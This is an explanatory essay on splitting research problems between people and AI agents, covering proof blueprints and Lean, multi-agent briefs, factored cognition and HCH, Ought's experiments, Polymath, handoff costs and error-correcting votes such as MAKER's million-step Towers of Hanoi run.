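# Dividing hard research problems between people and AI systems, and what expert oversight adds

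## What does it mean to divide research between people and AI?

Dividing research between people and AI systems means splitting a scientific or mathematical problem into smaller tasks, giving some to people and others to AI programs, and combining the results into an answer. People have long divided research among themselves. For example, a professor picks the question, a doctoral student runs the experiments, and a colleague checks the draft for mistakes. In 2025 and 2026, AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools such as web search or code execution, began to do a good part of the student's work and some of the colleague's.

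Such a split is called a *decomposition*. It consists of a set of subtasks and a rule for combining their results into an answer. A *subtask* is a piece of work with its own goal and output, given to one person or one AI instance (a single running copy of a model). Subtasks can be large or tiny. They are tiny in factored cognition, a proposal to solve hard problems with many small contributions from workers who never see the whole problem.

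### Three jobs and four decisions

A research project involves three jobs. The first is *direction*, which means deciding what the project's goal is and how to pursue it. The second is carrying out the subtasks, such as deriving a formula, writing code, or running an assay. The third is checking each result against what the subtask required. A mathematician working alone does all three, but it is useful to distinguish them because an AI system can take over one and leave the rest to people.

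*Ethical LLM-Assisted Research* (2026) presents a simple model of this division. A lead researcher, S, assigns tasks to a team of human executors. Language models then replace some or all of the executors, but S still formulates the problem, chooses and revises the approach, examines the evidence and makes the final decision. Someone other than S can also check the work. In the scheme of *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), an auditor examines whether each piece of work addresses the claim as the human stated it. The auditor may be an AI, but it does not make the human's decisions, much as a journal's referee reports errors and leaves the verdict to the editor.

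Directing research means deciding which problem to attack, which route to try, whether progress is real, and whether to accept the result. Suppose a hospital researcher notices that infections have risen on one ward. She could ask why they rose or which antibiotic clears them fastest, but she has staff for only one question. She chooses to ask why, and could then swab the sinks, compare the genomes of the bacteria from each patient, or go through the staff rota. She swabs the sinks, and three weeks later the swabs grow the bacterium found in the patients. The sinks might be the source of the infections, or every sink in the hospital might grow that bacterium and nobody has looked. Last, she has to decide whether the evidence is good enough to publish or to justify replacing the plumbing.

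The progress decision is easy to confuse with checking, but a checker can confirm that the laboratory identified the bacterium correctly and still be no closer to explaining the infections.

People make most of these decisions now, according to the available accounts. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a study of about 600 AI-assisted tasks, found that people set the goals while agents produced nearly all of the code and text. The study credits a person with selecting the goal even if the person only picked one of the AI's proposals. Participants described the most serious difficulty in each of 588 tasks, and in 447 of them a person helped the work progress, for instance by supplying missing context, changing the method or taking over. *From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), a survey of AI-assisted work in information theory, also found that people had formulated or selected the research question that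 mattered in each case. It warns that this finding describes the sample and does not set a limit on future systems.

Other papers prescribe who *should* decide. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) gives control of the decision points to the person accountable for the work, and *The End of Consensus Research?* (2026) leaves researchers to define the problems, test what agents produce and contribute new abstractions. These are sensible rules about responsibility, but they are weak evidence about who would decide best.

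### A small theorem in pieces

Mathematics gives the clearest example of a split. Let T be the theorem that if n is an odd number, then n² − 1 is a multiple of 8. (For n = 3, 5 and 7, the results are 8, 24 and 48.) T follows from two lemmas (intermediate results), A and B, and B follows from a third, C. This chain of lemmas is the *route*.

| Piece | Statement | What the worker needs to know | What the checker must confirm |
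|---|---|---|---|
| A | If n is odd, n² − 1 is the product of two consecutive even numbers. | The statement, and that consecutive even numbers differ by 2 | n² − 1 = (n − 1)(n + 1), and both factors are even when n is odd |
| C | Of any two consecutive even numbers, one is a multiple of 4. | The statement and the same definition | The numbers are 2k and 2(k + 1), and either k or k + 1 is even |
| B | The product of any two consecutive even numbers is a multiple of 8. | The statement, the definition, and C as a fact to use | One factor is a multiple of 4 and the other of 2, so the product is a multiple of 8 |
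| The join | A and B together imply T. | The statements of A, B and T | A delivers exactly the kind of product that B covers |

Each worker needs to know only part of the problem. The worker on A doesn't need to know about B or C. The worker on B needs the statement of C but not its proof, so can start before anyone has proved C. Real projects follow a similar rule. In *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), each statement comes with a list of the definitions needed to read it, and each proof comes with a list of the lemmas it uses.

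The step that combines A and B to give T needs checking, even though it looks trivial. Suppose the worker on A proves something slightly weaker, that n² − 1 is the product of two even numbers. This is true, and so is B, but together they no longer prove T. B covers only *consecutive* even numbers, and a product of two even numbers can be 2 × 6 = 12, which is not a multiple of 8. Both workers' results are correct, but the proof has a gap that only someone who compares A, B and T can see.

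If we draw an arrow from each piece to whatever relies on it, the example forms a tree in which C supports B, and A and B support T. If the proof of A also needed C, C would support two lemmas and the drawing would be a *dependency graph*, in which pieces can share support. The arrows must never form a circle, because a lemma would then help to prove itself. A plan of this kind for a formal proof is called a *blueprint*. *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025) describes a project open to volunteers, where a coloured graph showed which lemmas had proofs, which were ready to work on, and which still lacked prerequisites. The organisers had split every proof into small lemmas before inviting volunteers, but a small gap in the plan still turned up during the work.

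### What happens when a lemma is false

Now suppose whoever wrote out the pieces dropped one word, so that B becomes "the product of any two even numbers is a multiple of 8." This is false, again because of 2 × 6.

The workers on A and C don't notice that B is false, because their own lemmas are correct. The person who checks that the lemmas together imply T doesn't notice either, because A and B do imply T. Testing T on examples doesn't help, because T is true. Only the worker on B and whoever checks that worker's proof are in a position to catch the error.

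A lucky worker tries 2 × 6 in the first minute and reports a counterexample. A less lucky one spends the whole budget failing to find a proof, and someone has to guess whether the lemma is false or merely hard. In the worst case, the worker writes a fluent proof that applies C to two numbers that are not consecutive, and the checker skims it. The error then stays in the published proof of a true theorem until someone reuses B elsewhere and gets a false result. Caught early, the error can be fixed by adding one word and rechecking the join. If ten other lemmas already rely on B, someone has to recheck all ten.

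A *proof assistant* is software that prevents that worst case. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, the author writes definitions, statements and proofs as code, with help from a large shared library called Mathlib. Lean checks every inference against fixed logical rules and rejects any step that does not follow. Moradifam (2026) points out in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* that this reliability comes from rule-by-rule checking, not from conceptual understanding. An author can leave A and B unproved behind a placeholder and still have Lean confirm that they imply T. If B is false, Lean would accept that implication but reject every attempted proof of B. A person must still check that the formal statement matches the intended one.

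*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that does all this automatically. A language model writes the blueprint, and a separate prover works on each lemma, seeing only that lemma and the facts it may use. When a prover finds a counterexample, it proves in Lean that the lemma is false and records a diagnosis, and the system revises the blueprint. The system found false lemmas while working on 292 of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition, so a false B is a realistic concern, at least when a machine writes the blueprint. It solved 200 of the problems with the first blueprint and a total of 508 after sixteen rounds of revision.

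Some of the false lemmas left out a necessary condition. One blueprint included a lemma that every non-decreasing function on the natural numbers with f(ab) = f(a)f(b) must be a power function. The function that is always zero meets both conditions but is not a power function, and the next version added the missing condition f(1) = 1. In another lemma, doubling a number put a zero at the end of its binary digits, but the Lean library lists binary digits in reverse order, so the zero belongs at the front. By the time the system corrected this lemma, the plan also had a lemma about multiplying by four and a chain of others built on the same mistake, which the system discarded.

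### Coordinators, sub-agents and briefs

The *coordinator*, which can be a person or an AI instance, writes the subtasks, assigns them and decides what to do when the work that comes back is faulty. A *sub-agent* is a separate AI instance that receives one subtask and returns a report. The *brief* is the written instructions and background that come with the subtask.

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, describes a system that divides research among AI agents. A lead agent plans a search, creates sub-agents that work in parallel, reads their findings and decides whether it needs more. Its brief to each sub-agent should contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. The engineers learned this from early briefs that were as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that brief, one sub-agent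 studied the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025.

A much more detailed brief dates from August 2026. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked the company's model Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. When Sumner asked for more ideas, the coordinating Claude proposed seven directions and launched four. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* reproduces one of the briefs, which the coordinator wrote without human help and which runs to about 6,000 characters. It lists earlier sub-agents' files to read first, explains an idea to develop, sets four tasks, one of which is to attack the idea, and requires a final verdict of viable, empty or partial.

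About fifty minutes in, the sub-agent concluded that the suggested approach yielded nothing. It then used the same mathematical object in a different way and, after three and a half hours, returned a claimed proof that at least half of the function's nontrivial zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts. The coordinator responded, "my prior is that it's wrong". Later runs checked the claim and raised the proportion to about two thirds. Alpöge and Furman (2026), in *More than two thirds of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function*, credit Claude with the argument and take responsibility for the proof, which they verified.

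Anthropic chose what to publish here, and Claude wrote the explanatory notes on the transcript, but the brief and the sub-agent's own documents appear in full, and the division of labour is clear enough. A person picked the problem, one AI instance picked the routes, another dropped its route for a better one, and mathematicians accepted the result. The decisions that direct research can be split among people and machines, and a worker can end up making some of them.

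### Why the question is live in late 2026

AI systems now complete research tasks that take a skilled person hours. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own staff's work, and staff may have changed which tasks they hand over. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such data show far less capability on real work than the popular benchmark charts suggest.

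AI systems' judgement lags behind their ability to carry out research tasks. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that appears complete can also contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct. As execution gets easier, direction and checking become the scarce work. OpenAI's researchers mostly think they are still better than the agents at choosing promising ideas, but one of them, quoted in the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), was not at all sure that this would last.

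Sumner's session makes that doubt hard to dismiss. According to Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026), after posing the problem he mostly offered encouragement such as "keep going". Two questions remain to be tested against the evidence: when splitting a hard problem into subtasks works, and whether directing the work requires domain expertise, the knowledge and judgement that come from working in the field.

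## Can small contributions add up to expert work?

The sub-agent behind the one-half result had hours to work and could read its predecessors' files. Factored cognition gives each worker far less time and far less to read. If this approach worked, a group of non-experts could do an expert's job without any of them becoming an expert.

*Factored Cognition*, a project page from Ought, a nonprofit that was studying the idea by 2018, starts from a thought experiment. In 15 minutes at a computer, you can look up facts and do some calculations, but you can't learn enough physics to answer a question about a field you've never heard of. Now suppose you can hand tasks to 100 copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get the answer at once. If each copy has 100 copies of its own, you have 10,100 assistants and about 2,500 hours of thought. A third level brings the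 total to roughly 250,000 hours, or 125 years of full-time work, though nobody has thought for more than 15 minutes. The dispute is over whether all that work, done in 15-minute pieces, can replace the ten years a physicist might spend learning the field.

### Copies consulting copies

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described the limiting case in January 2016. Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. So Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best available way to define a person's enlightened judgement, but admitted that it had plenty of problems.

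Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* compares HCH with a plain chain of workers. Let H be a person with a time limit and x the problem. With three workers, the chain is

f(x, 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

The innermost H goes first, starting from a blank note, with two workers to follow. The next H gets the problem and the first worker's notes, and the last one gives the answer. In the recursive version, each H can call other H's and use their answers, up to a fixed total number of calls. Removing that limit gives HCH. The chain works only if workers can write and read the notes within the time they have.

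Nobody can employ a million fast copies of Hugh, so Christiano proposed training a model to stand in for them. In *iterated amplification*, a person first answers questions with help from several copies of the current model. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers faster, and copies of this model assist the person in the next round. If each round doubles the group's effective size, then after n rounds the model approximates a tree of about 2ⁿ workers without developers having to run the whole tree.

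The method is appealing for safety because the model learns from reasoning steps that people would endorse. The time limits are short because researchers can collect many training examples of what a person does in ten minutes, but very few of what a person does in ten years.

### One question in 15-minute pieces

Suppose a worker with no medical training is asked whether a 400-page trial report supports its claim that a new drug does not harm the liver. She can't read the report in 15 minutes, but she can pass on a *pointer*, a reference that lets another worker open the report and look at any part of it.

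1. She asks one assistant which pages mention the liver. He can't read 400 pages either, so he gives ten pages to each of 40 assistants. They find a table of liver enzymes on page 112 and a list of patients who left the trial on page 340.
2. She asks another assistant whether enzymes rose more in the patients who took the drug. He reads the table and says no.
3. She asks why patients left the trial. The answer is that nine of them, all on the drug, left because their enzymes had risen.
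4. She asks whether the table on page 112 includes those nine. It does not.

She replies that the report does not support the claim, and she is right. Nobody has read more than a few pages.

The weak point is step 3. An experienced reviewer of medical trials habitually asks about dropouts. If this worker never thinks to ask, the tree will return the wrong answer even if every assistant answers correctly. The scheme's remedy is to have some of the assistants first work out how to approach such a question. This works well if somebody can find the relevant advice and absorb it in 15 minutes, but for a question at the edge of a field, the advice may not exist yet.

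### Ought's experiments with people

Ought tried several versions of this with human workers. In one, 103 volunteer programmers worked in relay from September to November 2018 on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems need both mathematics and code. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before handing over to someone new. One programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle. The volunteers started 40 puzzles, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

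Much of the trouble came from the notes players left for each other. One player remembered opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needed the full ten minutes to read the notes. The same player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest chain, 41 people worked on one puzzle, and a one-line bug remained at the end. Finding a bug often requires understanding both the problem and the program, which is hard to do in ten minutes.

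This is weak evidence against splitting. Most of the volunteers played only a few rounds, and nobody ran a rigorous comparison with people working alone. Every player could also see the whole puzzle, which strict factored cognition does not allow.

Ought's Mosaic software was stricter, arranging questions in a tree and showing each participant only one. Ought (2018) reports seven one-hour sessions with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and similar organisations. In all but one session, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, a US college entrance test. Such people could presumably answer these questions alone, so the difficulty came from splitting them up. The team called the experiments exploratory and concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". It thought participants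 could become reliable with more practice and more time per question, but that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

The most informative test came in January 2020, when Ought asked in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* whether people who each see one step of an argument can together tell a good argument from a bad one. An expert, here someone who had read a whole film review by Roger Ebert, made a claim about the review that was clearly true or clearly false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, using subclaims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined each step.

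The judges had not read the review. Some saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with the quotations for and against it. At least four judges rated each step, and the argument passed only if every step passed. Ought also tested a version without subclaims and one in which judges saw only the claim.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
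|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with subclaims and quotations | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The group did catch invalid arguments. With subclaims, it accepted only one of 25 false claims, though it also rejected more than half of the true ones. But this result depends heavily on the pass marks, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true. Judges disagreed so widely about individual steps that other reasonable pass marks gave much worse results. With two of the alternatives Ought tried, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, compared with about half of all the claims. The arguments had one to five steps.

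Some of the errors show what readers can miss when they see a text only in pieces. One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. Anyone who read the whole review could work this out, since one of the characters is a college graduate, but the clues were scattered and no short quotation could correct the first impression. The opposite error also happened. A review might spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, so no single quotation would show that the film is avant-garde.

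The experts' only advantage over the judges was having read one page, far less than real expertise involves, and the tree still lost part of that advantage.

Evans (2020) announced these results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, a post on a forum for alignment research. Another forum member, Wei Dai, later commented that they did not seem very conclusive and asked whether this was the last update, having found nothing more recent. The human trials ended without a decisive result. Ought's list of its outputs contains no later experiment with people, and the next entries, from September 2022, are a tutorial and a software library for programs that combine language-model calls.

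### The Polymath projects

Mathematicians have had more success with small contributions. In early 2009, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge invited readers of his blog to look for a new proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem, a result about lines that must appear in any large enough part of a high-dimensional grid. He asked them to post half-formed ideas quickly instead of working alone. In 37 days, 27 people wrote about 800 comments, and Gowers announced that they had probably succeeded.

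A few professional mathematicians did most of the writing in Polymath, and Gowers and Terence Tao, both Fields Medalists, were among the most active. Everyone could read the entire discussion. So Polymath is good evidence that experts can pool small contributions, but Ought wanted to know whether people could do so without that expertise or access to the full discussion.

A later Polymath project hints that big advances come from individual experts. In 2013 Yitang Zhang, working alone, proved that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by less than 70 million. A Polymath group lowered that bound to 4,680. James Maynard, then a postdoctoral researcher, found a different method that gave 600 (Tao found it independently), and the group used that method to reach 246. The group was excellent at improving a bound once somebody had shown it how, but the two new methods came from individuals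 who had spent years on the subject.

### Does insight need one mind?

In 2018 Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI turned this worry into a challenge to Christiano. He imagined many copies of a bright person who knows only arithmetic, each running for one day, which is long enough to understand algebra. He asked how any number of these copies could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method for training neural networks that uses the curvature of the error, described by its second derivatives, without computing the full table of them. A copy might grasp a second derivative through a metaphor such as acceleration. But Yudkowsky saw no obvious metaphor for the whole method that would be good enough for engineering, and he thought someone who didn't understand calculus would be very unlikely to invent such a metaphor.

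The workers could run the method, because a large group following simple rules for handling symbols can carry out any computation, including advanced mathematics. But someone has to supply the rules. Yudkowsky compared workers in this position to an immortal dog trained to operate a computer. He added that their good intentions would not protect anyone, because people can't steer a calculation they don't understand. He also doubted that a system of slightly below-average people who each live for one day would ever invent the wheel.

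Christiano agreed that the disagreement was about how far cognitive work can be decomposed. He expected even people with little time to eventually converge on good enough answers, and he wanted to settle the question by experiment. The experiment would have to use simpler tasks, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of the time.

Alex Zhu's post *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* raises a similar doubt about a real mathematician. To "epistemically dominate" a reasoner means, roughly, to know everything the reasoner knows. HCH would need to do this for people to rely on it to judge a more capable AI. Srinivasa Ramanujan compiled nearly 3,900 results and credited his family goddess for his ability. Zhu accepts that explicit verbal steps are enough to verify the results, since later mathematicians have confirmed nearly all of them, but doubts that such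 steps could reproduce the intuition Ramanujan used to find them.

The post gives the example of a puzzle put to Ramanujan. The houses on a street are numbered 1 to n, and the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. If n is between 50 and 500, what are n and x? Ramanujan answered with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of problems, and said he knew the form of the answer as soon as he heard the question.

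In the comments on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, one reader argues that people exaggerate these flashes of insight. The solution can be broken into ordinary steps.

1. The numbers to the left of x add up to x(x − 1)/2, and those to the right add up to n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2. Setting the two equal gives x² = n(n + 1)/2.
2. Multiply both sides by 8 and add 1. The result is 8x² + 1 = (2n + 1)². Writing p for 2n + 1 and q for 2x turns this into p² − 2q² = 1.
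3. This is a case of Pell's equation, which mathematicians solve with continued fractions. Here the fraction is the one for √2, which is 1 + 1/(2 + 1/(2 + …)). Cutting it off at every second stage gives 3/2, 17/12, 99/70 and 577/408, and each of these supplies a p and a q. The last one gives n = 288 and x = 204, the only answer in the range.

The reader thinks an experienced mathematician could see the route to Pell's equation within a minute and that the link from there to continued fractions is standard. Continued fractions were a major theme of Ramanujan's work. Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks, is convinced Ramanujan worked out every step.

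This explains Ramanujan's answer, but it offers little support for factored cognition. A worker with school algebra could do the first two steps in 15 minutes, and a search engine might well lead them from the second to the third. But the mathematician who sees the route in a minute has first spent hundreds or thousands of hours on this kind of mathematics. Factored cognition is supposed to do without those hours, and some of what mathematicians learn in them is tacit, meaning they can't fully put it into words. The street puzzle also leads to a famous equation that anyone can look up, while work on a new theorem may not lead to anything already written down.

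### Larger trees and better notes

One answer to the objection is that the trees have been too small. The arguments in Ought's 2020 test had at most two levels below the conclusion. Ought hoped that trees of depth five would handle a much wider range of claims, and eventually claims about whole collections of books. More levels would probably have prevented the judges' mistake about the high-school activists, because someone could have looked for the characters' ages. They would help less with the liver question, where the worker at the top might never have asked about dropouts. Extra assistants below her would mostly have answered the questions she did ask.

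The workers could also accumulate what they learn in writing. A student halfway through a textbook has solved dozens of easier problems and picked up habits from them. A tree of workers would have to write down the same knowledge as definitions, worked examples and rules of thumb, which later workers could look up as needed. Scientists already build on written knowledge this way, so nobody has to reinvent calculus. But they have years to read, while the relay players had ten minutes. In Yudkowsky's example, each worker has only one day, which is too short to learn calculus. Notes would solve this only if no single worker ever needs to hold the whole concept in mind. Ought's trials used short puzzles and short texts and were not designed to test that.

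Some defenders also point out that small human trials can't refute the idea. The claim is about enormous trees that a trained model would imitate, and one discussion of HCH involved a hypothetical team of 2¹⁰⁰ copies, so ten volunteers failing to solve a hard textbook exercise in an hour is almost no evidence against it. Nobody seems to have expected the volunteers to succeed without extra tricks, such as storing answers for reuse or automating the splits. In the defenders' view, Ought chose tasks where success would have supported a case for safety, even though failure would not have refuted factored cognition.

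The point is correct, but if small-scale failures don't count against factored cognition, then we can learn only from successes, and Ought's were modest.

### Language models as the workers

Language models make much larger trees practical. In an early test, the research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020, arithmetic problems with nested brackets. GPT-3 got 66% of the simplest problems right when it worked through the expression in stages, against 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, the figures were 17% and under 2%. Splitting the problems helped at every level, but one wrong step could spoil an answer, and longer problems had more steps to get wrong.

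EleutherAI also tried word problems from a multiple-choice test, where guessing would score 20%. GPT-3 scored between 21% and 22.5% whether or not it saw worked solutions. The researchers suspected that the steps still contained large conceptual leaps, such as realising that a question calls for the formula distance = speed × time. Unlike an expression in brackets, a word problem doesn't show you where to split it.

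Ought's researchers also moved to language models. In *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert et al., 2023), people inspected a chain of model calls, found the step that was failing and broke it down further. Accuracy rose from 25% to 65% at describing the placebo used in a medical trial, and from 38% to 69% on questions about language-processing papers. The models are long out of date. The method relied on people who could see the whole chain and recognise a bad answer, so the results support careful supervision more than the use of workers who lack the big picture.

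Current models change the argument because they start with more knowledge than Yudkowsky's workers, a difference that neither he nor Christiano had to consider in 2018. Those workers start the day knowing arithmetic but not calculus. A 2026 model has already been trained on most calculus textbooks, so a tree of such models does not have to teach calculus. Goedel-Architect, the theorem-proving system described earlier, is fairly close to Ought's design because its provers never see the whole plan, and it solved most of its competition problems. But its provers already knew mathematics, so this result leaves open whether workers without that knowledge could together do a mathematician's work.

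Other recent systems, including Anthropic's, have moved away from small contributions and give each sub-agent a long brief and plenty of time. The sub-agent in Sumner's session found its proof by continuing after the suggested approach yielded nothing. A worker in Ought's scheme, given the same job, would have run out of the 15 minutes before reaching that point, or would have stopped there and reported that the approach yielded nothing.

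## Which problems gain from being split?

Much of the trouble in Ought's trials came from the information workers had to pass to each other, such as ten-page notes or the context of a quotation. Some problems require workers to pass far less. Herbert Simon, an economist and cognitive scientist, described such problems in his 1962 essay *The Architecture of Complexity*. He called a system *nearly decomposable* if the connections inside each part are strong and those between parts are weak.

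One of Simon's examples is a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the temperatures within a room even out in hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. You can therefore predict the temperatures in a room this afternoon without knowing anything about the rest of the building. To predict them for next week, you also need the other rooms' temperatures, but only their averages.

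A research problem is easy to divide when each worker can make progress alone for a while and a short summary is enough to combine the results. This depends a lot on how the problem is split. Suppose two chemists are improving a drug, and one tries to make the molecule bind more strongly while the other tries to make it dissolve better. They will keep undoing each other's work, because a change to one atom can affect both properties. If each chemist instead works on both properties of a different candidate molecule, they hardly need to talk until they compare results.

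### What a handoff costs

Even when a problem is split well, the workers have to share some information. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, weigh what is lost in these handoffs against the benefit of a shorter context, the text a language model has to take in at once. A model tends to make more mistakes as its context gets longer. A fresh copy that starts from a short note avoids this, but the note may leave out something the copy needs. Splitting helps when the fresh start prevents more mistakes than the missing information causes.

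Their running example is an agent that reconciles a ledger, one transaction per step. They suppose that a fresh agent gets about 1% of steps wrong, that an agent working through the whole ledger gets 5% wrong by transaction 22 and 19% by transaction 100, and that each handoff adds a 2% chance of failure. They chose these numbers to be plausible and did not measure them. If a new agent takes over after every five transactions, the chances of finishing the ledger without an error work out like this:

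| Transactions | One agent throughout | A new agent every five transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 85% |
| 20 | 57% | 71% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 16% |

At ten transactions the choice hardly matters. At 100 the relay is thousands of times more likely to succeed, though 16% is still poor.

Anchan and Sen then ran a ledger task with a real model. They measured how fast a single agent got worse and how much a handoff lost, and calculated from these that a relay of five-step agents should start to beat a single agent at about ten transactions. The relay did win at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within 9 percentage points of the prediction each time. The experiment covered only one task and one model. It also included no runs shorter than 20 transactions, so the crossover point is still a prediction.

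The same trade-off explains a disagreement among researchers. Sceptics of splitting have proved that a single agent does at least as well as any team that passes summaries, given the same information and computing budget. The proof assumes that the single agent makes perfect use of everything in its context, in which case a summary can only lose information. Real models use their context imperfectly, and the worse they use it, the more a split can help.

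Who designs the split matters too. Anchan and Sen cite an experiment by Jwalapuram and colleagues in which six automated multi-agent frameworks mostly did worse than sampling one model several times and picking the most consistent answer. On one task with a lot of context, where the automated frameworks failed, a split designed by an expert raised GPT-5's score from 57.0 to 96.5. This is only one task, but it is an early hint that deciding how to split a problem takes some knowledge of it.

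### Splitting has to be easier than solving

Somebody also has to make the split and put the results back together, and both can go wrong. Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, turn this into a simple condition. Let d be the chance that a model splits a problem correctly, m the chance that it merges the results correctly, and u₁ to u_w the chances that it solves each of the w parts. The chance that the whole procedure works is

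d × m × u₁ × u₂ × … × u_w.

None of these numbers is above 1, so the product can't exceed d × m. If the model splits and merges correctly 95% of the time each, it succeeds only about 90% of the time, even with perfect workers. If it can solve the problem directly 92% of the time, splitting lowers its success rate. With four parts that each come out right 97% of the time, the success rate after splitting drops to about 80%. That is still a big improvement if the problem is large enough that a direct attempt works only half the time.

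They tested a system that splits problems this way, using Llama 3 70B, a 2024 model from Meta. One task was to take a letter from each word in a list and join the letters together. Another was to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list, so the counting had to be done first. The comparison method solved each problem step by step several times and chose the most consistent answer, which kept its amount of computing similar to the system's. Each method attempted 100 problems at each of six sizes.

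Splitting the task worked worse than doing it in one go on short lists, but better on long ones. On the letter task, splitting became the better method somewhere between 20 and 50 words in one version of the test and between 10 and 20 in another. On the reversal task, it did so between five and seven words. These are toy problems with an obvious place to split, and a current model could probably handle much longer lists in one go, which would move the crossover. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues warn that some problems, especially in the natural sciences, are harder to split.

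Their system could also fail by leaving necessary data out of a subtask. Each worker received only its own subtask, so the model had to copy all the data the worker needed into the description. A faulty split could produce the instruction "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. The merging step sometimes rescued these cases because it had the original problem and could solve it from scratch. The formula above doesn't apply when this happens, since the merger no longer depends on the workers.

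### Small errors in long chains

If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, then n steps in a row are all right with probability pⁿ. A worker who gets 99% of steps right would therefore complete 100 steps without an error 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about 0.004% of the time.

Simon illustrated this with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, who both build watches with 1,000 parts. Whenever the phone rings, they put down what they are working on and it falls to pieces. Tempus builds each watch in one go, while Hora builds stable units of ten parts, then joins ten of those into a larger unit, and so on. If there is a 1% chance of a call for each part they add, Tempus finishes only 0.004% of the watches he starts, while Hora loses at most ten parts' worth of work per interruption. Simon estimated that Tempus would need about 4,000 times as long per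 watch as Hora.

In research, a checked result works like Hora's stable unit. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, and somebody can reliably spot a wrong step and have it redone, 1,000 steps take only about 1,010 attempts on average. This works best when checking a step takes much less effort than doing it. Software can check formal proofs with little effort, which helps projects such as the formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, but most research has no comparable check.

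When no checker is available, several workers can attempt each step and vote. If each of three workers is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. With p = 0.99, voting cuts the error rate per step from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10,000.

| Independent attempts per step | 100 steps all correct | 1,000 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 0.004% |
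| 3, majority vote | 97% | 74% |
| 5, majority vote | 99.9% | 99% |

Five times the work turns an almost certain failure into an almost certain success, if the attempts really are independent.

### A million moves without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this idea close to its limit. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which you move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so the experiment's 20 disks needed 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models had to write out the whole solution. They usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but with more disks their success rate fell to zero.

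MAKER gives every move to a separate call of GPT-4.1-mini, a small and fairly cheap model. Each call receives the rules, a strategy for solving the puzzle, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It returns the next move and the resulting position, both of which are passed to the next call.

For each move, the system collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree with each other (the worst case), the correct one wins with probability

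1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

Suppose one answer in 1,000 is wrong, which is roughly the rate for the model's shorter responses. With a lead of two votes, the chance of solving the whole puzzle without an error is about 35%. A lead of three raises this to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task ten times as long needs very few extra votes per step. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and MAKER made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

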